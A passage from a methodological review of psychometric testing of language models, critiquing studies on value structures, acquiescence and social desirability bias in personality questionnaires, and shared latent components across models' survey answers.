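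| Gemma 2 9B | 0.42 / 0.82 | 0.10 / 0.11 | 0.19 / 0.16 | 0.39 / 0.32 | 0.23 / 0.12 |
| Gemma 2 27B | none / 0.64 | 0.16 / 0.17 | none / 0.15 | 0.31 / 0.25 | 0.23 / 0.19 |

Gemma 2 27B is missing two results at temperature 0 because some values had no variance with the plain prompt and the answers weren't usable with the demographic prompt.

With the plain prompt, GPT-4's map was no closer to the human one than a map with shuffled labels. Some other models did better than chance, but none came close to the human map. This is mostly because of the design. At temperature 0, the 300 runs differ little except in the "he" or "she" wording, so the data contain about two distinct respondents. Rozen and colleagues conclude from the plain-prompt results that a language model can't be treated as an individual with coherent priorities, because its answers either hardly varied or were inconsistent. The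 inconsistent answers support this conclusion, but the lack of variation doesn't, since an individual with settled priorities would also answer the same way every time.

The value prompt had a misfit of 0.10 to 0.23, the lowest or joint lowest for every model and temperature except Gemma 2 27B at 0.7, where the demographic prompt was slightly better. A misfit of 0.10 is hard to judge without knowing how much human maps differ from each other. Rozen and colleagues had data from 49 cultural groups, but they don't report how far a single group's map is from the pooled one.

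They also checked whether showing the model all 57 items at once affected the results. When they gave the two Llama models one question at a time, the value prompt was still the best, at 0.14 for the larger model and 0.18 for the smaller. But these results need checking, because the published figures for three of the four prompts are identical at both temperatures, which is unlikely to be a coincidence.

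GPT-4's results with names may be partly due to a ceiling effect. At temperature 0, six values had the same average score, 0.66 above the model's overall mean, probably because nearly every run gave them the top rating. Values whose raw scores are the same in every run correlate perfectly with each other once centred, because their centred scores change only when the run's mean changes. The six values were two kinds each of self-direction, universalism and benevolence, which are close together on the circle. If the correlations were based on centred scores, the ceiling effect alone would have put these values near each other on the map, as the theory predicts.

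### Why naming a value produces a circle

To explain their result, Rozen and colleagues looked at how naming one value affected the scores of the others. The named value scored highest, its neighbours on the circle also scored high, and scores fell with distance to their lowest on the opposite side. Plotted around the circle, the scores looked like a sine wave for every model except Gemma 2 9B.

A curve of this shape is enough to produce the circle. Suppose that when the prompt names value $a$, value $i$ gets a centred score of $A\cos(\theta_i - \theta_a)$. If the researcher names each of 19 evenly spaced values equally often, the covariance of values $i$ and $j$ is

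$$\frac{1}{19}\sum_{a} A\cos(\theta_i-\theta_a)\,A\cos(\theta_j-\theta_a) = \frac{A^2}{2}\cos(\theta_i-\theta_j)$$

The correlation is then $\cos(\theta_i - \theta_j)$, the ideal circle.

The researchers supplied the variation they measured, since they created a respondent for every point on the circle and the 300 runs contain only about 20 different descriptions. But the order of the values on the map came from the model. If a model had simply raised the named value and left the rest alone, every pair of values would have correlated at −1/18, and the map would have had no order. The prompt about obeying rules doesn't mention tradition or stimulation, so the model must have connected those values to obeying rules.

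The prompts that name no value are better evidence against the objection. Given only a title and a surname, Gemma 2 9B had a misfit of 0.12 at temperature 0.7, and given demographic details, both Gemma models had misfits between 0.15 and 0.19. But the same demographic prompt gave misfits of 0.74 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for Gemini Pro, so a good fit depends heavily on the model.

A model could get the order right just by knowing which values people tend to hold together. Researchers have found similar circles in text embeddings, discussed in a later section, which don't involve answering questions. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027) distinguishes the claim that a model simulates people from claims about the model's own characteristics. For the second kind, it cites the requirement that the attribute exist in the model and that changes in it cause changes in the score. With the value prompt,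 the researcher's phrase causes the changes in the score, so the result can't show that the models have values of their own.

The match with human data is better evidence that the models can simulate people. For that claim, Lin requires the match to hold when the prompt and task change but the construct stays the same. Rozen and colleagues' table doesn't meet this standard, because a single model's misfit can range from 0.11 to 0.75 depending on how the prompt describes the person.

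### Scoring values from free text

If questionnaires are the problem, a researcher can instead score what a model writes. Ye, Xie and colleagues (2024) did this for 17 models in *Measuring Human and AI Values Based on Generative Psychometrics*, with one row of data per model. GPT-4o wrote five open questions per value, such as whether to follow your own vision for a project or conform to the team's plan. GPT-3.5 Turbo split the answers into short statements, and a fine-tuned Llama 3 model classified whether each statement supported or opposed each relevant value. Each value's score was the average of these classifications across statements, from −1 to 1.

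The same models also answered a 40-item Schwartz questionnaire. Its correlations between values were almost all positive, which Ye and colleagues attribute to some models giving higher ratings in general. Centring didn't produce the expected pattern. The free-text scores came closer, with positive correlations between neighbouring values and negative correlations between opposing ones.

Stimulation and conformity are on opposite sides of the circle, so their scores should correlate negatively. In the data from the paper's appendix, they correlate 0.61 on the questionnaire and −0.47 in the free-text scores. The negative correlation depends on one model, Vicuna 7B, and is about zero without it. Vicuna gave no usable answers to the questionnaire, so it couldn't have had the same effect there.

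Power and universalism, another opposed pair, correlate −0.64 in the free-text scores. Only three small Qwen models have positive scores for power, and without them the correlation is −0.25. The −0.64 may therefore reflect the difference between weak and strong models more than a conflict between values. With 17 rows, a correlation has to be at least about 0.48 in either direction to be statistically significant, so the whole pattern is fragile.

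The scoring method alone could also produce the circle. One statement can count towards several values, so a statement that favours the model's own vision over the team's plan may raise its self-direction score and lower its conformity score. The scoring model learned partly from items in 44 psychological questionnaires, and Ye and colleagues acknowledge that what it learned about how values relate may explain the more coherent results. A good test would have separate raters score each value without seeing the other values.

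Ye and colleagues also tried the method on 791 blogs written by people. Most values were near their theoretical neighbours on the map, but conservation was far from the other three broad groups. For the same broad value, the scores correlated at only 0.04 to 0.09 with those from an older method that counts value-related words. Either method could be flawed, but correlations this low don't validate the new one.

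The free-text scores predicted which of two models was safer on a separate benchmark with up to 86% accuracy, compared with 57% for questionnaires. The 86% came from a different set of values, Geert Hofstede's cultural dimensions. Accuracy with Schwartz's values was 73%. Each test used only four models, so these figures are very uncertain.

### Sorting 140 statements

Making respondents choose between statements also prevents blanket agreement. In a Q-sort, a method that the psychologist William Stephenson developed, people sort statements into columns of fixed size, from most to least important. Every respondent's scores then have the same mean and spread, so they don't need to be centred afterwards.

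*Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gave 140 moral statements to 35 people and 12 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. People sorted the statements into nine columns, scored from −4 to +4, with eight statements in each of the outermost columns and 28 in the middle. The models ranked all 140 statements, and a script put them into the same columns. Each model ranked the statements ten times at each of two temperatures, which gave 240 sorts.

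The statements can't test the circle, although Schwartz's theory guided their selection. Forty-two of them concern justice and the welfare of all people, and none concern stimulation, humility or control over resources. The human reference is also a different kind of structure, because Zheng and colleagues correlated people instead of items. They found three groups of like-minded people, whose typical sorts they called Empathic Protection, Civic Decency, and Liberty & Accountability.

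They then compared people and models using Procrustes alignment in three dimensions, with a similarity score where 1 means identical. The highest score was 0.372, for GPT-5.1. The Gemini 2.5 models scored between 0.04 and 0.07. This is no better than chance, since a rough calculation gives about 0.1 for unrelated sets of points.

The two sets of coordinates measure different things, so these low scores don't show that the models have unusual priorities. A statement's human coordinates are its positions in the three typical sorts, while its coordinates for a model come from a principal components analysis of the ten runs and describe how its position varied between runs. A model that reproduced the same human sort perfectly in every run would have no such variation and get no score. Two Qwen models gave the same ranking in every run, and Zheng and colleagues rightly reported their similarity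 as undefined.

In a simpler and more informative comparison, Zheng and colleagues correlated each model's average sort with the closest of the three human sorts. The median correlation was 0.14 and the highest was 0.33, so the models' priorities differed from those the people reported.

Some of that difference may come from how people understood the task. The largest human group put statements such as "It is unjust when two people doing the same work receive very different pay" in the lowest column, which the instructions defined as extremely unacceptable. They also put statements condemning homelessness and blind obedience there. They seem more likely to have been rejecting unequal pay, homelessness and blind obedience than the principles against them. Only six of the 35 listed English, the language of the statements, as a native language.

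The models' rankings also depended on the wording of the prompt. Zheng and colleagues tested GPT-5.1 with the original prompt and a paraphrase, running each version three times. At temperature 0, the average rankings from the two versions correlated only 0.10. Most of this disagreement must have come from the wording, because individual runs with the same prompt correlated 0.48, so averages of three runs should have correlated about 0.7 if they differed only by random variation.

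## Separating traits from response bias

When GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 answered the HEXACO-60 in Peereboom and colleagues' study, reverse-keyed items from several traits loaded on the first factor. Differences in how strongly respondents tend to agree with items would produce such a factor. Researchers can measure this tendency by comparing a respondent's answers to items with opposite keys.

### Agreement on the 50 IPIP items

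Sühr and colleagues did this in a separate experiment from their work on the BFI-2. They gave the 50-item IPIP questionnaire to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 without personas, and compared the models with 1,015,342 people who had answered it online. After recoding, they took each respondent's average score on the forward-keyed items and subtracted the average on the reverse-keyed items:

$$a = \bar{s}_{\text{forward}} - \bar{s}_{\text{reverse}}$$

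Someone who answers 4 to one item and 2 to its opposite scores 4 on both after recoding, so $a$ is 0. A program that answers 5 to everything scores 5 and 1, so $a$ is 4. People averaged close to 0. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 had values of about 1.5, significantly higher than people's (p < 0.005). GPT-4's value of 0.6 was higher than 89% of people's, which was not significantly unusual.

This measure pools all five traits, although IPIP doesn't balance the keys within each trait, so trait scores can raise $a$. A respondent with no tendency to agree would still get an $a$ of 0.54 by scoring 5 on the three traits with mostly forward-keyed items (agreeableness, conscientiousness and imagination) and 3 on the other two. GPT-4's 0.6 may therefore come mostly from its trait scores. But trait scores alone can't raise $a$ above about 1.1, so GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 must have had some tendency to agree.

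### A measurement model with a trait and a bias

Meyer and colleagues avoided this problem by analysing each trait separately. They treated each of their 56 models as one respondent, with no persona and at temperature 0. In their measurement model, the answer of respondent $i$ to item $j$ is

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j t_i + b_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

where $m$ is the midpoint of the scale, $t$ is the respondent's trait level relative to that midpoint, $b$ is the response bias and $\varepsilon$ is noise. The keying $k$ is +1 for a forward-keyed item and −1 for a reverse-keyed one. On a five-point scale, a respondent with a trait level of 1 and a bias of 0.5 will average 3 + 1 + 0.5 = 4.5 on the forward-keyed items and 3 − 1 + 0.5 = 2.5 on the reverse-keyed ones, before recoding. Half the difference between these averages is the trait level, 1. Half their sum, minus the midpoint, is the bias, 0.5.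 (Applied to a single trait, Sühr and colleagues' $a$ is twice this bias.)

The same two averages indicate whether respondents differ more in the trait or in the bias. With enough items the noise averages out, so the forward mean is $F = m + t + b$ and the reverse mean is $R = m - t + b$. Across respondents, their covariance is

$$\text{Cov}(F, R) = \text{Cov}(t + b,\; -t + b) = \sigma_b^2 - \sigma_t^2$$

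because the two cross terms cancel. A positive covariance means that the bias varies more than the trait, and a negative one means the opposite. If the trait and the bias are uncorrelated, $F$ and $R$ both have a variance of $\sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2$, which gives the correlation and then the share of the variance that is due to bias:

$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_t^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_t^2} \qquad\Rightarrow\qquad \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_t^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}$$

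Meyer and colleagues calculated $\rho$ from the 300 IPIP items:

| Respondents | Openness | Conscientiousness | Extraversion | Agreeableness | Neuroticism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 56 models | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| 51 models, without those that gave one constant answer | 0.63 | 0.57 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.59 |
| 20,993 people | −0.73 | −0.74 | −0.75 | −0.69 | −0.82 |

For neuroticism, the bias share is (1 + 0.68)/2 = 84% in the models and (1 − 0.82)/2 = 9% in people. Across the five traits, the share ranges from 81 to 90% in the models and from 9 to 16% in people. Leaving out the five constant models lowers the models' range only to about 78 to 87%.

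These percentages describe differences between models, so the 84% for neuroticism is not the share of any one model's score that comes from bias. If developers all train their models towards a similar character, the models will differ little on the traits, and even a modest bias will account for most of the remaining variance. Models still differ strikingly from people. A person who agrees with "I worry about things" usually disagrees with "I keep my cool", but a model that agrees with the first more than other models do also tends to agree more with the second.

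### How the bias becomes a factor

After recoding, a bias towards agreement raises the scores on forward-keyed items and lowers the scores on reverse-keyed ones. For two recoded items of the same trait,

$$\text{Cov} = \begin{cases} \sigma_t^2 + \sigma_b^2 & \text{same keying} \\ \sigma_t^2 - \sigma_b^2 & \text{opposite keying} \end{cases}$$

If the neuroticism shares are treated as variances, the models have a trait variance of 0.16 and a bias variance of 0.84. The covariance between two items is then 1.00 if they are keyed in the same direction and −0.68 if they are keyed in opposite directions. In people, the same calculation gives 1.00 and 0.82, so the keying hardly matters.

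On a scale of five forward-keyed and five reverse-keyed items, each with a noise variance of 1, the two largest eigenvalues would be 4.7 and 1.3 in the models and 5.05 and 0.95 in people. The models' leading component would be the bias, because its loadings are positive on the forward-keyed items and negative on the reverse-keyed items, and the trait would come second. In people, the leading component would be the trait, with all ten loadings in the same direction. A researcher who kept every component with an eigenvalue above 1 would therefore find one factor in people and two in the models. An oblique rotation would then turn the models' two dimensions into a forward-keyed factor and a reverse-keyed factor that correlate at −0.68, close to the pattern in the GPT data.

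When items for different traits share a response bias, factor analysis also merges the traits. Even if extraversion and conscientiousness are unrelated, a forward-keyed item for one has a covariance of 0.84 with a forward-keyed item for the other, compared with 1.00 for two forward-keyed items of the same trait. In a questionnaire with five such traits and ten items each, the bias has an eigenvalue of 21.5, compared with 1.3 for each trait. The largest eigenvalue of random data with 56 respondents and 50 items is above 3, so parallel analysis would keep the bias and discard all five traits.

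Adding up a scale's items cancels the response bias only if half of them are reverse-keyed. If a share $p$ of the items is reverse-keyed, the average recoded score is $m + t + (1 - 2p)\,b$. On the 50-item IPIP questionnaire, the bias adds $0.4b$ to the imagination score and subtracts $0.6b$ from the emotional stability score. The two scores will therefore correlate negatively across models even if the traits are unrelated.

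The bias has these effects only when it differs between respondents. If one model answers under 100 personas and leans towards agreement by the same amount each time, its average answers shift but the correlations stay the same. So the agree bias of GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 doesn't by itself explain why their persona data lacked the five traits. But when Sühr and colleagues fixed the first answer, their design could make the bias vary, because a model that tends to repeat its earlier answers will agree more in runs that start with "Agree". This may be why Llama 2's items formed two components in that condition.

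### The same split in people

Psychologists know this pattern from human data. In *The Development and Validation of the Epistemic Vice Scale*, which concerns bad intellectual habits, 39 of the 40 items split into two factors by keying, and the other item loaded on neither. The split also affected the scale's apparent validity. Forward-keyed items correlated 0.64 with conspiracist thinking, while reverse-keyed items correlated only 0.22.

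*A valid and reliable measure of nothing* describes an experiment in which some people rated statements about whether they could change their intelligence. Their answers formed a single factor. Others rated the same statements with "intelligence" replaced by the meaningless word "gavagai", and their answers formed two factors, one for each keying direction. After recoding, those two factors correlated at 0.59, which corresponds to a bias share of about 20%. By this measure, the 56 models answered Big Five items less consistently than people answered the "gavagai" items.

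A keying split can also arise without any tendency to agree. *Distorted correlations among censored data* explains that items such as "Am the life of the party" are so extreme that people with moderate and low extraversion both choose the lowest answer. For "Am a very private person", people with moderate and high extraversion do the same. This clustering at the lowest answer weakens negative correlations more than positive ones, so items with the same keying appear to belong together. It could have contributed to the factors in the GPT data, where many answers hardly varied. It can't account for Meyer and colleagues' result, because it can weaken a negative correlation between the means of forward- and reverse-keyed items but can't make it strongly positive.

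### Consistency on 29 instruments

If bias causes most of the differences between models, Cronbach's alpha should depend on how many items are reverse-keyed. In a long scale, the average covariance between recoded items is approximately

$$\sigma_t^2 + (1 - 2p)^2\,\sigma_b^2$$

With the neuroticism variances, this falls from 1.00 for a scale without reverse-keyed items to 0.16 for a balanced scale. In people, it falls only to 0.91.

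Meyer and colleagues tested this on 29 instruments, their term for scales or tasks that each measure one trait or facet. Five measured the IPIP traits, and the other 24 came from a set of risk-taking questionnaires and tasks that 1,507 people had completed. The tasks also have a kind of keying. In a choice between two lotteries, for example, the risky one may be option A in some problems and option B in others. A risk-seeking model will switch between labels, while one biased toward the label B will choose B every time.

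Across the 29 instruments, the average correlation between items fell almost linearly as the share of reverse-keyed items rose (r = −0.95). Instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items had an average inter-item correlation of 0.61 and alphas between 0.85 and 0.96, which researchers would normally consider excellent. On balanced instruments, the correlation was about zero, and one task had an alpha of −0.52. Negative values are expected because a response bias pushes the recoded items of a balanced scale in opposite directions. The trend was much weaker in the human data (r = −0.41). Human responses were less internally consistent than the models' on one-sided instruments and more consistent on balanced ones.

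They also checked several other explanations:

- **Negation.** Reverse-keyed items often contain "not" or "don't", which language models handle unreliably. Without the negated items, the forward-reverse correlations on the IPIP traits changed by between −0.03 and +0.08.
- **Prompt format.** The trend held in all ten conditions (r from −0.83 to −0.95). They varied whether the model saw earlier items, whether it generated an answer or the researchers took the probabilities, and whether the answer options were in reverse order.
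- **Size.** Models with up to 7.5 billion parameters and larger ones had nearly the same trend in every condition.

The prompt checks used only open-weight models because the researchers ran the proprietary ones in a single format. Reversing the answer options for every item is also a weak check, since the bias still affects all the items in the same direction. Meyer and colleagues suggest, but haven't tested, reversing the options for half the items, which could separate the bias from the trait without rewriting the questionnaire.

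Among the 46 open-weight models, which had 1 to 70 billion parameters, larger models were slightly less biased. The correlations between size and absolute bias were −0.14 to −0.25, and none was significant. However, with 46 models a correlation must reach about −0.29 to be significant, so a modest effect of size is quite possible.

The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini and Grok, were less biased than the open-weight ones. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness and roughly double on openness and extraversion. On a summary measure of bias across the instruments with reverse-keyed items, proprietary models averaged 0.23 and open-weight models 0.48, while the average person scored 0.09. The human figure understates most people's bias, because averaging cancels the biases of those who agree too much against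 the biases of those who agree too little. The median person is a better comparison, and by that standard the best current models are not far from the human range on personality items.

A stable response bias could produce a stable profile, so stability isn't evidence against bias. Such a bias could also account for the model-specific profiles in *Measuring Behavioural Signatures of Large Language Models through Psychometric Profiling*, which are harder to recognise across languages. Meyer and colleagues found that each model's bias was stable in direction and size, at least within one type of instrument. A better test is to score the forward-keyed and reverse-keyed items separately. If the two profiles disagree, a researcher could get a different personality profile for the same model by choosing other items.

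### Where the bias comes from

Sühr and colleagues suspect that models tend to agree because of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a stage of training in which people rate a model's replies and the model learns to produce the kind they rate highly. If raters prefer replies that agree with them, the model may learn to agree in general. Meyer and colleagues object that this would push every model towards agreement, but some models in their data lean towards disagreement. They also argue that a preference for answers that look good would affect the trait estimate rather than the bias estimate, because it raises agreeableness whichever way an item is keyed.

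The objection rules out only the possibility that feedback training pushes all models in the same direction. Developers use different raters, data and methods, so this training could make one model agree too much and another too little. Meyer and colleagues tested only models that had already been through feedback training, so they can't tell whether the bias was there before.

*Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) asked five models yes-or-no questions about legal texts in English, German and Polish. Its published counts suggest that most of the models lean towards "yes" in English, although the paper concludes that they lean towards "no", whether "no" expresses agreement or disagreement. A model that answers "yes" to "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" should answer "no" to "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?", so a consistent model would answer "yes" exactly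 half the time across the two wordings. In English, four of the five models answered "yes" 60 to 65% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 49% of the time.

Braun got the opposite result because he used the wrong baseline. He compared the "no" answers with how often the models chose the second option in a neutral version of the question, but in the "disagree" wording, "no" corresponds to the first option. By the same calculation, all five models leaned towards "yes" in Polish (53 to 81%), while the German results went both ways (43 to 67%). Agreement is therefore more common than Braun thought, but the direction still depends on the model and the language. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) also found that some models strongly prefer "yes" and others strongly prefer "no", including current reasoning models.

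The most direct way to settle the dispute is to compare models before and after the later training. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for a different bias, towards benevolent answers, in five sizes of Qwen2.5. Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, increased the bias at every size except 3 billion parameters, with the largest increase at 32 billion. Later training can evidently create a bias in survey answers, but nobody in this dispute has yet run the same comparison with forward-keyed and reverse-keyed personality items.

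### Removing the bias from a factor analysis

Researchers can include the bias in the factor model as an extra factor. Aichholzer (2014), in *Random intercept EFA of personality scales*, added a factor with a loading of exactly 1 on every item before recoding and estimated only its variance. The other factors then describe what remains. He tested this on two Big Five questionnaires with a random sample of the German population. The bias factor explained only 2.8% of the variance in one questionnaire and 7.5% in the other, but removing it made the trait factors clearer. Their Tucker congruence with a perfect simple structure rose from 0.78 to 0.84 in the first and from 0.73 to 0.90 in the second. The correction should matter more for language models, whose bias accounts for much more of the differences between respondents.

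Balanced scales need the additional factor too. *A validation of the Japanese adaptation of the Big Five Inventory-2* points out that reverse-keying half the items of each BFI-2 scale cancels the bias in the scale scores, but not in the correlations between single items. Even in the scores, the bias cancels only if it is equally strong on both kinds of item. *Measuring single constructs by single items* considers this improbable, partly because many reverse-keyed items contain a negation.

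Sühr and colleagues could not fit an agreement factor to their three models, but their attempt is not a good test of this method. Their code gives each of a trait's 12 items its own loading on the agreement factor. An unrestricted factor like this could just as easily capture the trait itself, and it has many more loadings to estimate from 100 rows. Aichholzer's version adds a single parameter and would be easier to fit.

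Meyer and colleagues did not factor-analyse the items, so it is unknown whether the Big Five would appear in their data after such a correction. Traits accounted for only 10 to 19% of the variance between models in trait and bias levels, and 56 respondents are few for 300 items. Their statistical model also leaves out other response habits, such as preferring the midpoint or the extremes of the scale. Kriegmair and Wulff showed with word ratings that removing response bias can leave more than noise, although the remaining differences may not follow the Big Five.

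## Interpreting one dimension shared by many questionnaires

Response bias is one reason the Big Five may not appear when the respondents are whole models. Another is that traits that are mostly separate in people are correlated across models, so a model's score on one trait largely predicts its scores on the others.

### Four traits that merge

In the largest study of this, *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn first assessed five candidate Big Five inventories for content validity, which is how relevant the items are to what they are meant to measure and how fully they cover it. For example, an item about enjoying parties is a reasonable measure of extraversion in a person, but it is less relevant to a chatbot because chatbots don't go to parties. Items in their original human wording did not reach sufficient content validity, but items adapted for language models could.

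Zierahn then gave the best of the five inventories to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the total variance in scores, and four of the five traits correlated at 0.92 or more. If the fifth trait were unrelated to the others, a single component would account for

$$\frac{1 + 3 \times 0.92}{5} \approx 75\%$$

of the variance in the five standardised trait scores.

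The 3% may reflect consistent but very small differences between models. Even if the other 97% were pure noise, the average of 100 scores from each model would have a reliability of 3/3.97, or about 0.76. Such small differences support a conceptual argument that *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026) had made a few months earlier. It compared models' answers to personality tests with six defining characteristics of personality and found that the answers fully met none of them.

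Zierahn also compared base models, which have only learned to continue text, with instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning seemed to move scores towards socially desirable traits. The desirable traits will therefore rise together in a table that contains both kinds of model, just as pooling two models creates a correlation. But this is unlikely to be the whole explanation. With equal numbers of both kinds and no correlation within either, the two kinds would have to differ by almost seven within-group standard deviations on each trait to produce a correlation of 0.92.

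### One component from 45 questionnaires

*The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses* extends the question to 45 questionnaires, on subjects from anxiety and inner speech to religion and sexism. Plisiecki and colleagues gave them to 50 models under three framings, prompting for each item separately. The neutral framing did not specify who was answering. The human-simulation framing asked the model to answer as a typical human would. The LLM-analog framing asked it to answer as itself, using whatever in its own functioning came closest to the experience described in the item.

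To get one score per questionnaire, they extracted factors from the models' answers, or principal components when a questionnaire had at least as many items as models with complete answers. They kept only the first factor or component. Model $m$'s score on questionnaire $q$ is the sum of its standardised answers $z$, weighted by the items' loadings on it:

$$S_{mq} = \sum_i \lambda_{qi}\, z_{mi}$$

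The BFI-2 therefore contributes one number per model, not five trait scores. Plisiecki and colleagues standardised the scores on each questionnaire and ran a principal components analysis on the table of 50 models by 45 questionnaires. With the neutral framing, the first component accounted for 47.1% of the variance and the second for 12.0%. In a table of random numbers this size, the first component would account for about 8%, so the result is not due to chance.

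The 47.1% is a share of the variance in questionnaire scores, which can be much larger than the share of the variance in the models' individual answers. Suppose that a questionnaire has 40 items, each with a variance of 1, and that a tendency shared with the other questionnaires accounts for 0.1 of each item's variance. The rest is noise that is uncorrelated between items. When the researcher adds up the items, the tendency contributes $40^2 \times 0.1 = 160$ to the variance of the sum and the noise contributes $40 \times 0.9 = 36$. The tendency therefore accounts for 82% of the variance in the questionnaire score, compared with 10% of the variance in each answer.

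The study also has no comparable figure for people. Many of the 45 questionnaires measure distress or its absence, including anxiety, depression, self-esteem and satisfaction with life, so people's scores would probably also share a large component.

Standardising the scores removes all information about how much the models differ. The percentage would be the same whether the 50 models' scores spread over a tenth of a point on every questionnaire or over three points. One dimension can therefore account for much of the variation between models in one study, while variation between models is only a small part of the total variance in the other. If both figures came from the same data, the shared component would account for 0.471 × 0.03, or about 1.4%, of the total variance.

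They come from different data, though, and Plisiecki and colleagues' models didn't agree especially closely. The variance between models on a typical item was 0.87, a standard deviation of almost a full point. Some of that is sampling noise, because each model answered once at a temperature of 1. Three items happened to appear twice with identical prompts, and the models repeated their answer 70.5% of the time.

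### Three attempts to interpret the component

Plisiecki and colleagues correlated the answers to each item with the models' positions on the component, then looked for what the items with high correlations had in common.

They first represented the meanings of the words as numerical vectors. Items with higher predicted correlations were close to words for distress and for bodily symptoms and reactions, such as "dizziness", "trembling" and "grief". Items with lower predicted correlations were close to words about sponsorship and catering. The prediction explained only 6.9% of the variance across the 1,324 items used to fit it. Averaging the vectors of an item's words also captures negation poorly, so "I am often dizzy" and "I am never dizzy" get similar vectors.

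These results suggested that models differ in how readily they claim to have experiences. A model that won't claim to feel grief can still estimate how a typical person would answer, so the human-simulation framing should reduce disagreement between models, especially on items about experience. The framing reduced the variance between models by about 61% on a typical item. The largest reductions included items about mental imagery, inner speech and empathy, but also items about being persistent and caring about how one dresses.

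Items whose disagreement fell more also tended to lose more of their loading on the questionnaire's first factor (rank correlation −0.215). This may partly be an artefact of the method. For 16 questionnaires, which contain more than half of the items, the neutral loadings came from components of unstandardised answers. In such an analysis, an item's weight depends on its variance, so an item whose variance falls more than the others' will lose weight regardless of its content.

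Plisiecki and colleagues also averaged each model's neutral answers, giving more weight to items on which disagreement fell more under human simulation. This average correlated at 0.864 with the component, which they took as support for their interpretation. But they did not recode the reverse-keyed items, and since disagreement fell so much overall, the average probably includes most of the items. A model that simply chose higher numbers than other models would score high on it. To show that experience matters, they would need to compare the weighted average with an unweighted average of the same answers.

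In the most informative attempt, three psychology students who did not know the hypothesis rated 300 items on six properties. Plisiecki and colleagues could match 289 of these items to correlations with the component. In the table, rater agreement is 1 if the raters agree perfectly and 0 if they agree no more than by chance. The last column gives each property's weight in a regression on all six.

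| Rated property | Rater agreement | Correlation with the item–component correlations | Weight alongside the other five |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inner-life content | 0.65 | 0.23 | 0.23 |
| Observable behaviour | 0.68 | −0.23 | −0.09 |
| Beliefs and judgements | 0.48 | −0.05 | 0.04 |
| Dependence on a human world | 0.10 | −0.03 | −0.01 |
| Pleasantness of the content | 0.78 | −0.32 | 0.03 |
| Social desirability | 0.73 | −0.39 | −0.41 |

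Only inner-life content and social desirability had weights that clearly differed from zero. Models at the high end of the component, such as Command R7B, tend to agree more than other models with statements about feelings and less with statements that make the respondent look good. GPT-5.4 Pro is at the opposite end, but GPT-5.4 is near the middle, so the component doesn't simply separate developers.

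Together, the six ratings explained 22.1% of the variance in the item correlations (after a standard transformation). This variance is between items, not between models. No set of ratings could explain all of it, because some of it is sampling error. With at most 50 models, a weak correlation has a standard error of about 0.14.

### Could the component be a tendency to agree?

The regression can't rule out a general tendency to agree. Such a tendency would raise every item's correlation with the component by a similar amount, and the regression only explains why some correlations are higher than others.

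The items with the strongest correlations fit either explanation. Those with positive correlations include having overwhelming emotions when upset and considering one's colleagues to be friends. Seven of the ten items with the most negative correlations come from the BIS/BAS scales, a questionnaire about sensitivity to threat and reward. They include being hurt by criticism and acting on the spur of the moment. In the published questionnaire, 1 means "very true for me" and 4 means "very false for me". If Plisiecki and colleagues kept this order, a negative correlation means that models at the high end of the dimension agreed with these statements too.

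One of the 45 questionnaires consists of the meaningless "gavagai" statements, which can't describe an inner life. If scores on this questionnaire also correlate strongly with the component, a response habit would be the more likely explanation.

### Giving answers that look good

Social desirability can affect several traits at once, as Salecha, Ireland and colleagues showed in *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024). They gave models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, with a fresh context for each batch. When they increased the batch from one question to 20, GPT-4's average conscientiousness score rose from 3.25 to 4.20, and its neuroticism score fell from 2.87 to 2.02. All five traits moved in the desirable direction, by an average of 1.20 human standard deviations. Developers have since replaced all the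 models, so the experiments are now mainly of historical interest.

Their explanation is that models infer from the questions that someone is evaluating their personality. GPT-4, Claude 3 and Llama 3 recognised a personality survey from five questions with over 90% accuracy. Even when the prompt contained a single question, telling GPT-4 that it was taking a personality survey had about the same effect as asking five questions at a time.

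It would be premature to call this impression management, because GPT-4's scores were all fairly close to the midpoint when each prompt contained only one question.

The same shift would appear if a model answered neutrally when an isolated item didn't seem to apply to it, and more freely once it recognised a questionnaire written for people.

Salecha and colleagues also tested whether a tendency to agree could explain the result. GPT-4's shift toward desirable answers fell from 1.22 to 0.54 human standard deviations when every item was reverse-keyed, and was 1.15 when every item was forward-keyed. Agreement can't be the whole explanation, because a model that only agreed more would have moved in the undesirable direction on the reverse-keyed version.

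Meyer and colleagues' point that desirability affects the trait estimate, not the bias estimate, follows from adding it to their measurement model:

$$x_{ij} = m + k_j t_i + b_i + s_j d_i + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

$d$ is the respondent's tendency to give the answer that looks good, and $s_j$ is +1 if agreeing with the item looks good, −1 if it looks bad and 0 if it does neither. On a conscientiousness scale, agreeing with the forward-keyed items looks good and agreeing with the reverse-keyed ones looks bad, so $s_j = k_j$. The forward mean is $m + t + d + b$, and the reverse mean is $m - t - d + b$. Half their difference is $t + d$, so balancing the keys leaves all of $d$ in the trait score.

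The 10 to 19% of variance that Meyer and colleagues attributed to traits may therefore include desirability, which would leave even less for the separate traits. Desirability can't explain why mean scores on forward and reverse items correlated positively across their 56 models, because on its own it would make that correlation negative.

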